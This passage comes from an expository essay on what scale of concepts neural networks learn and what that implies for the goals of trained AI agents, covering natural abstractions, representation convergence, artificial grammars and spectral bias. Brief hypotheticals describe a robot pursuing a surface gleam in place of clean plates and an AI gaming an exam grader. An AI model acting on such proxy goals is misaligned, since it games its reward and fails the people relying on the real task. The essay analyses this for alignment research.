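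Lang replied that he usually needs very little information. If he meets an animal in the street and wonders whether it will bark, knowing that it is a dog is almost enough. He also thought Ngo was being inconsistent, because recognising dogs takes a lot of intelligence, so on Ngo's account the concept should involve a lot of compression, and if compression means simplicity, "dog" should be simple. Lang himself thinks that compression is a property of the whole function f, and that it makes no sense to ask how compressed the step from one picture to one neuron is.

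They seem to have had different uses of a concept in mind. The label "dog" is nearly enough for guessing whether something will bark. But an agent that wanted to fill a planet with dogs would need to know about lungs, food and breeding, and how it treated doubtful cases (a wolf cross, a robot dog) would depend on the details of f. Ngo's way of counting fits this agent better, and by that count a dog is surely more complex than a molecule of fixed shape.

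But training may not penalize concepts in this way, and Ngo earlier judged a goal's simplicity by whether an agent can state it in concepts it already uses. Attaching value to an existing feature may require changing only a few weights, while a network that does not already represent a particular molecule would have to learn that feature first. For a system trained on ordinary scenes, the goals that are easy to learn would therefore include many about things larger than molecules. This is probably the best version of Lang's case, but it is weaker for a system trained on many chemistry texts, which would already have concepts of molecules too.

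### A wide field can hold a narrow detector

A unit's receptive field sets an upper limit on the size of the patterns it can detect. A unit whose field is 11 pixels wide can't detect a pattern that takes 63 pixels to identify, but a unit whose field covers the whole picture may respond to something only a few pixels wide.

In practice, most units depend heavily on the middle of their fields. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the region that influences a unit occupies only a fraction of its theoretical field, and that the influence fades from the centre in a bell curve. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes how to map this region by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's output and adding up the results over many images. The map shows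 a soft round spot within the square theoretical field.

The number of routes from each pixel through the network explains much of this. Along one row of pixels, three layers of width 3 give the final unit a field of seven pixels. From left to right, these pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to that unit. If all the weights are equal, the middle pixel has seven times the influence of an end one.

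More layers make the spot wider, but slowly. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) models the spread of influence as diffusion and derives that, at stride 1, its width grows with the square root of the number of layers. For equal weights in kernels of width 3, the standard deviation after n layers is √(2n/3) pixels. A hundred layers have a theoretical field 201 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only about 8, so about 95 per cent of the influence along a row comes from the middle 33 pixels. Trained networks have unequal weights and often use larger strides, so their influence can spread further. Still, influence stays fairly local by default unless training spreads it.

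Even if every pixel influenced the output equally, the network might not be tracking large-scale structure. Suppose a network scores every 11-pixel patch for how much it resembles fur, then averages the scores to decide whether the picture contains a dog. The final unit depends on every pixel, so its effective receptive field is as wide as the picture. But its output is a sum of separate values for small patches, which is the sort of function Ngo described. Cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them would change little except the scores of patches that cross the cuts. We can't tell from the receptive field whether real image networks recognise dogs in something like this way, so that has to be measured separately.

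### Size in the picture and size in the world

Lang argues from features that cover large parts of an *image* to goals about larger structures in the *world*. But size in an image is not a reliable guide to size in the world, because an object's width in a picture depends roughly on its real width divided by its distance. A dog 80 centimetres long at four metres and a figurine four centimetres long at 20 centimetres both have a ratio of 0.2, so they span the same number of pixels. A cell can fill the frame of a microscope image, while a village in a satellite photograph may fit inside the 11-pixel field of a shallow unit.

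So even if a unit responds only when a dog-shaped pattern fills the frame, a goal that relies on it might not be about anything as large as a dog. A very small model, well lit and close to the lens, might activate the unit, and so might a printed photograph. The same problem applies to the dishwashing robot that pursues a white gleam. Even if the gleam covered every pixel of the robot's input, a lamp could still produce it.

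Some systems can recover real size. Two cameras, or one camera that moves, give evidence about distance, and so does a nearby object of known size. A robot that has to lift things will learn that figurines and dogs weigh different amounts. If training often rewards telling them apart, f may come to include a feature for real size. But this feature would come from varied training and the demands of the task, and adding convolutional layers would not be enough to produce it.

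A similar gap exists for time. A unit that covers a four-minute recording has a long field in the input, but if a machine played the recording at a hundred times normal speed into a microphone that sampled a hundred times as often, the unit would receive the same list of numbers in 2.4 seconds.

### Many copies of a structured thing

Suppose none of this applies, and an agent's goal really concerns whole dogs, with all their parts in the right relation. The goal may still be a sum at a higher level:

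V = U(f(region 1)) + U(f(region 2)) + …

The parts within each region interact as strongly as Lang requires, but separate regions don't interact at all. Convolution is built this way, since it applies the same detector at every position, and summing a dog detector's outputs gives a rough count of dogs. The packing argument therefore applies to V, and f sets the smallest size that counts.

Suppose a picture is 640 pixels wide and high, and each copy of a pattern needs its own square as wide as the detector's field. A detector with an 11-pixel field leaves room for 58 × 58 = 3,364 copies, and one with a 63-pixel field leaves room for 10 × 10 = 100. The wider field produces fewer, larger items, but the agent still tiles the picture with them. The real-world equivalent might be a planet covered in the smallest possible dogs, which would be very different from molecular squiggles but not much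 closer to anything people want.

Whether U counts copies matters a lot. Lang's example, "is there a dog", is a yes-or-no feature, and one dog anywhere in view activates it. An agent that valued only this feature would gain nothing from a second dog, except perhaps as a backup. A goal could also concern the relations between all the regions, as a goal about a film's plot concerns the order of its scenes, and then no sum over copies would capture it. Deep features by themselves don't make any of these forms of U more likely than the others.

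### Recognising something and valuing it

An image classifier labels pictures and does nothing to bring about what they show. Its features are evidence about f, but Lang's conclusion is about U∘f, and that depends largely on which features U picks out. A delivery robot might have an excellent dog detector because it needs to avoid dogs, but its goal could be about parcels, or about the beep its scanner makes at each delivery.

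The small features are also still available. A network that detects dogs must first detect edges and patches of fur, and many designs, such as ResNets, have shortcuts that carry the activity of earlier layers to later ones. So a system whose largest features span whole scenes will usually have features of nearly every smaller size, and U could attach to any of them. The objection shows that large features will be available to build a goal from, but not that training will produce a goal built from them.

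Lang himself relied on a gap of this kind when he answered Ngo's comparison with hedonic utilitarians. He doubted that philosophers' statements about hedonium show much about what they care about, since they may still listen to complex music, raise families and seek status through philosophical argument. But he accepted that even their partial interest in hedonium gives some intuition for how an AI might care about squiggles.

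If an AI's goal forms from whatever features correlated with reward, the size of its deepest features matters less than which features predicted reward well and were learned early. For the dishwashing robot, "gleam" and "clean plate" both predict the supervisor's score. Detecting a gleam, which is a patch of white, takes a layer or two, while detecting a clean plate takes many more. The robot might therefore have attached its goal to the gleam before it had any concept of a plate.

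## A box of gas: the natural abstraction hypothesis

If a network has features of nearly every size, it would help to know which concepts any good learner will end up with. In 2021, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, began a project to test one answer, his *natural abstraction hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have short summaries containing all the information about them that matters far away, people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones.

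### What still matters at a distance

A one-litre box of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Fully describing their motion would take six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for velocity. But the pressure is enough to tell whether the lid of the box will hold, and the temperature is nearly enough to tell whether the box will burn someone's hand.

Wentworth's main explanation for this is chaos. When two balls collide, a small error in the angle of one becomes a larger error, and the next collision enlarges it again. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, an error of a billionth of a degree would grow to ten degrees after ten collisions. Each molecule in air collides billions of times a second, so its exact position at one moment soon becomes useless for predicting anything elsewhere. In a closed, insulated box, the collisions don't change the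 number of molecules, their total energy or the volume, and these determine the temperature and pressure.

The same reasoning applies to animals and machines. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and where it is heading, but the movement of each of the cat's hairs never affects the mouse in a way the mouse could predict. Wentworth expects different minds to arrive at the same summaries because information about the other details is lost before it reaches any of them.

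### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, as a doctor might use "infection" to explain a fever and a cough. Suppose the observations come in parts X₁, X₂ and so on, such as the detailed states of well-separated chunks of gas. A latent Λ is *natural* over those parts if it meets two conditions:

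- **Mediation.** The parts are independent given Λ. For two parts, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each part alone is enough to work out Λ.

In a gas that has settled down, temperature approximately meets both conditions. You can measure the temperature of every chunk by putting a thermometer in any one of them. Once you know the temperature, knowing about the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no further information about the molecules in another.

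A looser form of redundancy requires only that you can still recover Λ when you leave out any one part. The two forms can differ a lot. If you roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, any 999 of the rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, but a single roll gives a very poor one. Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other, so that each part alone gives a good estimate.

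They work through the numbers for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

The more common face nearly meets the redundancy condition, because it differs between the two batches only about 2 per cent of the time. Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common face in the first. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the more common face is seriously uncertain only for biases between 0.47 and 0.53. Those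 biases make up 6 per cent of the range, and each leaves at most one bit of uncertainty, so the average is at most about 0.06 bits.

But the more common face is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If you know only that the coin favours heads, seeing 900 heads in the first batch should still make you expect about 900 in the second. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, and either batch alone gives a good estimate of it, so Wentworth and Lorell treat it as an approximate natural latent.

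### What the theorem guarantees

Their basic result is that any latent that meets mediation determines any latent that meets redundancy. This is because if two parts have nothing in common except what passes through Λ, anything you could learn from either part alone must also have passed through Λ. In the coin example, any variable a learner uses to explain everything the two batches have in common must determine the more common face to within about 0.12 bits, twice the error in redundancy.

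The main theorem applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob. It assumes that they agree on what two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, are, that they make the same predictions about them, and that each agent has a latent which accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. The proof of the "only if" half uses the fact that Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same argument, of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

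The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that Bob has the concept of temperature, let alone that he cares about it. His latent could be a complete list of the positions and velocities of the molecules in one chunk of gas. Temperature is a function of that list, but Bob may never calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that he would have the concept. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts share, so storing it is an efficient use of a predictor's limited capacity. It is plausible that neural networks do this, but that has to be tested empirically.

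### Whether networks converge

Most of the evidence comes from work on a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Their test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten other pairs whose pictures an image model represented most similarly, and the ten whose captions a language model represented most similarly. They scored the models on the average fraction of pairs that the two lists shared, and more capable language models scored higher.

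Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. With 1,024 pictures, one pair of models scored 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance, which means their lists shared between one and two of ten neighbours on average. With 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car, but in a large one the image model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the score for image and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange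 the details differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) found a different problem: some similarity scores rise simply because networks are wider, or because deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pictures and captions and measured the scores that unrelated inputs get. For a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So networks seemed to converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how everything is arranged overall.

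Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of both results. They show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they regard convergence on an overall map as an open question. They also argue that the collapse Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to the test becoming stricter, since the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a larger collection. That seems right, but it doesn't defend a claim of agreement on fine detail, because the stricter test measures that agreement.

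*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to separate the relations between inputs from the distances between them, and argues that the relations converge, both locally and across the whole collection. Its evidence for convergence across the whole collection is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total distance. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the local one.

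Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had an average similarity of 0.864 before training, when their weights were random, and 0.612 after training. This is probably because networks of similar design treat similar inputs similarly even before training. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns more generally that high scores may reflect chance correlations, and recommends looking at how a network uses its representations in a task. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

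Together, these results support a modest version of Wentworth's hypothesis. Networks trained on pictures and text made by people mostly learn the same broad categories. Since people chose what to photograph and write about, it is hard to tell how much of this overlap comes from the physical world and how much from us.

### Objections and replies

Several critics have argued that the mathematics leaves out how a mind stores its concepts. A strong cipher preserves all the information in a message, but nobody can read it without the key. Two networks could likewise hold the same information in forms that no practical method could translate. Wentworth agreed and said this had become his main line of work.

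Another objection is that the definition depends on how you divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position tells you which side both are on, but if you describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between them, those two variables may not share that information. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, since causes act locally and it makes little sense to use variables that mix distant places. His critics weren't convinced, because physicists use midpoints all the time. A similar objection could be raised about the gas, since you have to choose how coarsely to describe the molecules to get to temperature.

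Another problem is that some of the early theorems described what information survives infinitely far away. A gear's speed matters across a workshop but not in another galaxy, and most human concepts are about things that matter at the shorter distance. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and the 2025 theorems allow for approximation and don't need an infinite limit.

Even people don't always share concepts. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia steer by imagining a reference island moving against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great trouble working out what they meant. Wentworth claims that natural concepts are well separated, so two people who both have a concept won't have slightly different versions of it. He doesn't claim that every mind uses every natural concept. A tribe near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. *Abstractions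 are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis and notes that its argument overlaps with an earlier post on how abstractions depend on the observer. One critic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if minds that fail to converge don't count. The question is fair, and "a wide variety of learners" is too vague to answer it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in concepts alien to ours, at least where it matters. For example, an AI whose goal was high exam marks might do better by predicting the grader as a physical object than by thinking about what the questions mean. Very capable AIs might also converge on the same concepts as one another, but not on ours.

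### Natural concepts come in every size

If training builds goals from concepts a network already has, the hypothesis implies that some large-scale goals are easy to learn. Training could make a network with a feature for temperature value a warm room by changing a few weights, whereas a goal that specified the position of every molecule in the room would take more numbers than any network could store. A goal about a natural latent might also survive a change of theory, even though Ngo expects goals to shift towards whatever is simple in an agent's new concepts. If the new theory makes the same predictions and explains what the parts share, it must still determine the old latent.

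But the warm room and the list of molecules differ in level of abstraction, and comparing them shows little about grain. A water molecule is a fraction of a nanometre across, yet its shape is as natural an abstraction as temperature. You can work out that shape from any drop of pure water, and once you have it, knowing how the molecules jostle in one drop doesn't help you predict how they jostle in another. Wentworth makes a similar point about tree DNA. The sequence that many related trees share is a natural concept, but if only one tree were left, most of its sequence would not help predict anything far away.

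Networks seem to find such concepts. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters and others as a set of atoms in space, yet the best matches between the two kinds were closer than any reported between image and language models. The better the models were at predicting energy, the more their representations resembled the best performer's. On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that carried little information. So these concepts are natural to systems trained on plenty of chemistry, as a general-purpose AI probably is.

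This doesn't make every squiggle a natural abstraction. A concept of a molecule that doesn't exist anywhere wouldn't help a network predict anything, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the network to have one ready-made. The hypothesis does allow goals about things as small as common molecules, and an agent could describe an unfamiliar molecule by combining concepts of atoms and bonds.

The redundancy condition is a problem for Lang's view that learned features will concern how distant parts fit together. Neither of two pixels alone reveals whether they differ, so their difference isn't a natural latent over the two pixels. Likewise, if three objects are on the floor of a room, no single object reveals that there are three. Relations like these can be natural latents if the parts are larger. Each of two photographs of the same dog can show how its head joins its body, and each of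 two years of court records can show whether a country's judges take bribes. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the agents have already agreed on the parts, which can be drops of water or years of court records.

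## Artificial grammars: when networks learn extended patterns

Training may not give a network a feature for a large pattern, even if the pattern is a natural one and the network's receptive field is wide enough for it. Whether it does depends partly on how many examples the pattern takes to learn. This is hard to measure with photographs and books because nobody can list all the patterns in them. Some researchers therefore train networks on artificial grammars. They wrote the rules, so they know exactly how far each pattern extends.

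### A grammar with known rules

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) introduced a family of such grammars, the *Random Hierarchy Model*. Each string starts as a class label. A rule replaces the label with a short group of high-level symbols, much as a dog in a picture consists of a head and a body. Further rules replace each of those symbols with a group of lower-level ones, as a head consists of eyes, ears and a muzzle, and so on through L levels. Every label or symbol has m interchangeable expansions, called synonyms, and a program picks one at random each time. The rules are also chosen at random, but then stay fixed. No group of symbols can come from two different parents, so each string has exactly one correct label. The network is trained on finished strings with their labels and has to label new ones.

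Suppose there are 10 classes, 3 levels and 4 synonyms per symbol, and each symbol expands into 2 symbols. The strings are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 symbols long. The label has 4 possible expansions, as does each of the 2 symbols below it and each of the 4 symbols below those. A class therefore contains 4 × 4² × 4⁴ = 4⁷ = 16,384 strings, and the ten classes contain 163,840. In general, there are n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)) strings, where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms per symbol, d is the length of a string and s is the number of symbols in each expansion.

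Deep networks needed only a tiny fraction of these strings. Cagnetta and colleagues counted the task as learned when a network made less than a tenth of the errors of random guessing. Convolutional networks with one more layer than the grammar had levels got there after about

P* ≈ n_c × m^L

examples. In the invented case this is 10 × 4³ = 640. The formula holds for large m, so 640 is only a rough estimate, but the gap widens quickly as the grammar gets deeper:

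| Levels | Length of string | Examples a deep network needs | Possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 160 | 640 |
| 3 | 8 | 640 | 163,840 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,560 | about 10.7 billion |

With these settings, doubling the string length quadruples the number of examples needed. The label depends on the whole string, and changing a single symbol can change it. A network that labels new strings correctly has therefore learned a pattern eight symbols wide from about one in 256 of the possible strings.

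Shallow networks did much worse. The number of examples a two-layer network needed grew in proportion to the number of possible strings. If it needed even a tenth of those strings, it would need about 16,000 examples for the three-level grammar and a billion for the four-level one.

### Finding the hierarchy by counting

The deep networks could learn from so few examples because small groups of symbols carry some information about the label. Suppose the pair "b c" opens 6 per cent of the strings in one class and 1 per cent in another. If the pair "e a" is about as common as "b c" in every class, the two pairs are probably synonyms. A learner that has found all the synonyms can replace each pair with a single symbol, which turns eight symbols into four. Repeating this gives two symbols and then the label.

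The number of examples needed depends on when real differences in frequency become larger than accidental ones. If each level uses v different symbols, there are m × v valid pairs at the bottom level. The L choices leading from a label down to one pair can be made in m^L ways, and a given pair results from m^L/(mv) of these on average. Because the rules are random, the true frequencies differ between classes by a fraction of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). In a training set of P examples, a given pair appears in a given place about P/(n_c × mv) times for each class, so chance shifts its observed frequency by a fraction of about 1/√(P/(n_c × mv)). The real differences stand out once the second fraction is smaller than the first, which happens when P is greater than n_c × m^L.

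This matches the number of examples at which the deep networks learned the task. To test whether the networks were grouping synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activity changed. Once the networks had trained on about the same number of examples, swapping the lowest-level synonyms made little difference from the second layer onwards.

They then changed the rules so that every group of symbols was equally common in every class. The hierarchy was still there, but small groups no longer carried any information about the label. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all strings. The simplest task of this kind is parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The feature "these two pixels differ", which showed that a goal need not decompose over places,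 is parity for a string of two. A network can easily learn parity for two pixels from the four possible pictures, but parity for many pixels is very hard to learn. This limits Lang's argument. Features can depend on how distant parts fit together, but networks learn such features much more easily when the smaller parts already carry some of the information.

The Random Hierarchy Model has this kind of signal partly because it is designed so that no two parents share an expansion. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out that without this constraint, random rules would usually make the symbols nearly independent, and the strings would hardly reflect the hierarchy.

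Real languages do have ambiguous groups. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let symbols expand into either two or three others, so the network also had to work out where each group began and ended. The same stretch of symbols could have several readings, as "the complex houses" does in English, where "houses" may be a noun or a verb. If expansions into two and into three are equally common, each extra level multiplies the examples needed by 8 times the number of two-symbol expansions per symbol. The number of examples grows faster than it does without this ambiguity, but still far more slowly than the number of strings. The examples needed grew as predicted for both convolutional networks and transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The theory describes a procedure that could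 learn the rules this way, but nobody has proved that gradient descent carries it out.

### How far back a language model can learn to look

Language models mostly learn without labels, by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of strings from the Random Hierarchy Model. Neighbouring symbols tend to come from the same parent and are strongly correlated, while distant symbols may share only a remote ancestor and are weakly correlated. In a training set of P strings, chance alone produces correlations proportional to 1/√P, and the network can't learn from real correlations weaker than this. More data lowers the threshold, so the network can use symbols further back.

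If two symbols' nearest common ancestor is ℓ levels up, the number of strings needed to detect their correlation is roughly

P_ℓ ≈ v × m^(2ℓ−1)

In one experiment, v was 32, m was 8 and each symbol expanded into two. Leaving out a constant factor of 4/3, learning to use the preceding symbol takes 256 training strings, learning to use the last three takes about 16,000, and learning to use all seven takes about a million. The transformers' errors fell in steps at roughly these numbers of strings. When Cagnetta and Wyart let a model see only the last few symbols, its errors stopped falling at the corresponding step.

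In the labelling task, by contrast, networks learned all the levels after about the same number of examples. The label is at the top of the hierarchy, so it correlates most weakly with the smallest groups. A network with enough data to detect these correlations can also find the higher levels. So what a network is trained to predict partly determines whether it learns short patterns long before extended ones.

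Real text lacks the neat levels of an artificial grammar, but its correlations also fade with distance t, roughly as t^(−β). The noise in measuring them shrinks as P^(−1/2), where P is the amount of training text, so the range over which they can be detected grows as P^(1/(2β)). Cagnetta and Wyart found a β of about 1.4 in Shakespeare's plays, read letter by letter, so doubling the range requires 2^2.8, or about seven times, as much text. The errors of trained transformers levelled off where this formula predicts, and Wikipedia articles gave similar results.

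In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with tokens instead of letters. They used TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Besides β, they measured an exponent γ for how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more preceding text is known. If extra data helps mainly by extending the range, the gap between a model's loss (the number that training reduces) and its minimum should shrink in proportion to P^(−γ/(2β)).

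| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Extra data needed to double the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | about 3.4 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 3.7 times |

The losses of models trained from scratch fell at close to the predicted rates, though the theory hadn't been adjusted to fit them. This is good evidence that much of what a language model gains from extra training text comes from learning to use context from further back. But in these experiments that context reached back only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The theory hasn't been tested at the scale of commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. If the TinyStories figure held at that scale, using text a hundred times further back would take about 3,300 times as much training data.

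In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect no fixed limit on the length of the patterns networks can learn. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. They proved that, for any length k, training such a network to predict the next token well enough ensures that no test of limited complexity that examines k tokens in a row can distinguish its output from real text. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document. The theorem doesn't bound the amount of training data, so it is consistent with the finding that networks need a lot of data to learn long-range patterns.

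Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, found a similar progression in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data and can then generate new data from pure noise. On the artificial grammar, the number of examples needed to satisfy the rules at level ℓ was proportional to m^(ℓ+1). A model trained on 100 million tokens of web text produced a jumble of words. After a billion tokens it put neighbouring words together sensibly but couldn't sustain a sentence, and after 10 billion its text stayed coherent for longer, though it still wandered. An image model first produced textures, then vague regions of colour, then parts that looked like objects, and finally whole scenes. Favero and colleagues also compared the generated pictures with real ones using a separate image network. The pictures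 matched first in the network's early layers, which detect local details, and later in the deeper ones.

### Simple statistics come first

Other experiments show that networks strongly favour simple patterns early in training. One way to measure a function's simplicity is to write it as a sum of waves, much as a musical chord is a sum of pure notes, and to count slower waves as simpler. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten waves, the slowest with 5 cycles and the fastest with 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest was ten times as tall as the slowest. Small random changes to the trained weights also disrupted the fast waves most. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes a mathematical explanation of this bias that applies to some kinds of network in certain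 situations.

Another measure is the *order* of a statistic, which is the number of variables it combines. The average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, and the correlation between two pixels is second-order. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes the hypothesis that classifiers use low orders first and add higher ones as training continues. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) reports this sequence in a two-layer network, whose errors barely fell during long plateaus between the steps.

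Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the hypothesis on modern image classifiers by editing pictures from one class to have the low-order statistics of another. One simple edit gave a photograph of a Pekinese dog the pixel values typical of goldfish pictures, which left it looking like a dog with reddish fur. After about 1,000 training steps, when shown pictures edited to match another class's first- and second-order statistics, one type of classifier chose that class over 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. By the end of training, the classifiers were much less sensitive to these edits and often chose the other class less than 10 per cent of the time.

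Language models followed a similar course. They did well on random text with realistic single-token frequencies before they did well on random text with realistic token-pair frequencies. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) likewise reports that a model learns short-range information before longer-range correlations.

A bias towards simple statistics is compatible with the results on grammars, because a network can build extended patterns out of low-order statistics. The correlation between a pair of symbols and the label involves only a few variables. Once the network represents each pair by one new symbol, a pair of new symbols is just as simple, although it covers four of the original ones. A pair at the third layer covers eight. The bias can therefore lead a deep network to extended patterns, provided there is a detectable signal at each step.

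### Low frequency does not mean large

The frequencies in these experiments describe how a network's output changes as its input changes, not the size of anything in the input, so a bias towards low frequencies doesn't imply a bias towards large things. For example, in a picture where each pixel is black or white, the brightness of the top-left pixel is a low-frequency function because it changes smoothly with the input, even though it concerns a single pixel. Whether the number of white pixels is odd depends on the whole picture, but the answer flips whenever any one pixel changes, so this function has the highest possible frequency.

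Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, distinguish the frequency of a function, which is how rapidly its output changes with its input, from the frequencies within an image, which are low for broad areas of light and shade and high for fine detail. They gradually blended one photograph into another and recorded how a classifier's output changed. As training went on, the output changed more smoothly between photographs of the same class and more abruptly between photographs of different classes. A good classifier therefore has a low frequency within a class and a high frequency between classes, whatever the size of the things it recognises. The two kinds of frequency are related in practice, because the classifiers most easily learned functions of the broad light and shade that dominate natural photographs.

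Even image frequency is a poor measure of what a feature represents. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that features at different levels can be parts of objects, such as the eyes and mouth of a face, rather than simple frequency components. An eye has both a broad shape and fine edges, so it spans more than one frequency band. A blurred close-up of a bacterium consists mostly of low frequencies, though the bacterium is tiny.

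The order of a statistic also has little to do with how much of the input it spans. A second-order correlation can link pixels in opposite corners of a picture, while a fifth-order relation can be confined to five neighbouring pixels. A bias towards low orders or low frequencies is therefore not, by itself, evidence that networks learn tiny patterns or large ones. The results on range are more direct evidence about grain, but only about grain within the input.

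### When extended patterns pay

These experiments suggest that a network learns an extended pattern when the data contain a strong enough signal, the network is deep enough to build the pattern from smaller ones, and doing so reduces its errors. They give little evidence of an inherent preference for extended patterns. Cagnetta and Wyart cite earlier experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler, non-hierarchical rule. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical grammar. When a short pattern is enough for the task, a network may not learn a longer one, and shortcuts in image classifiers are a likely example.

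None of these networks chose actions to bring about an outcome. In Lang's notation, the experiments therefore help to explain which features f computes, but they don't show which of them U would assign value to.

They do suggest what a goal attached to one of the deeper features would be like. Swapping synonyms hardly changes the deeper layers, so such a goal would treat many different strings as the same. It would be highly abstract, and its grain would be large for its setting.

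The order of learning may also matter, since the dishwashing robot may learn to detect gleam well before it learns to detect clean plates. Belrose and colleagues found that classifiers stopped relying on the simplest statistics later in training, presumably because better features gave fewer errors. The robot might likewise switch from pursuing gleam to pursuing clean plates if some gleaming plates were dirty and the supervisor marked them down. But if every gleaming plate in training was clean, pursuing gleam would not lower the robot's score, and it might keep that goal even after it learned to detect clean plates.

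## Image classifiers: texture, shape and invisible detail

A photograph of a dog contains many patterns that could identify the animal, such as its outline, the arrangement of its eyes and muzzle, the texture of its fur, and regularities too faint for anyone to see. These patterns nearly always occur together, so a network can score well in training by using any of them. Researchers have to separate the patterns to find out which ones a network uses.

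### Cat shapes with elephant skin

The usual account was that image networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this account with pictures whose shape and texture belong to different categories. They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and elephant. They then used style transfer to redraw the objects with the textures, making 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They asked people and networks to name one category for each.

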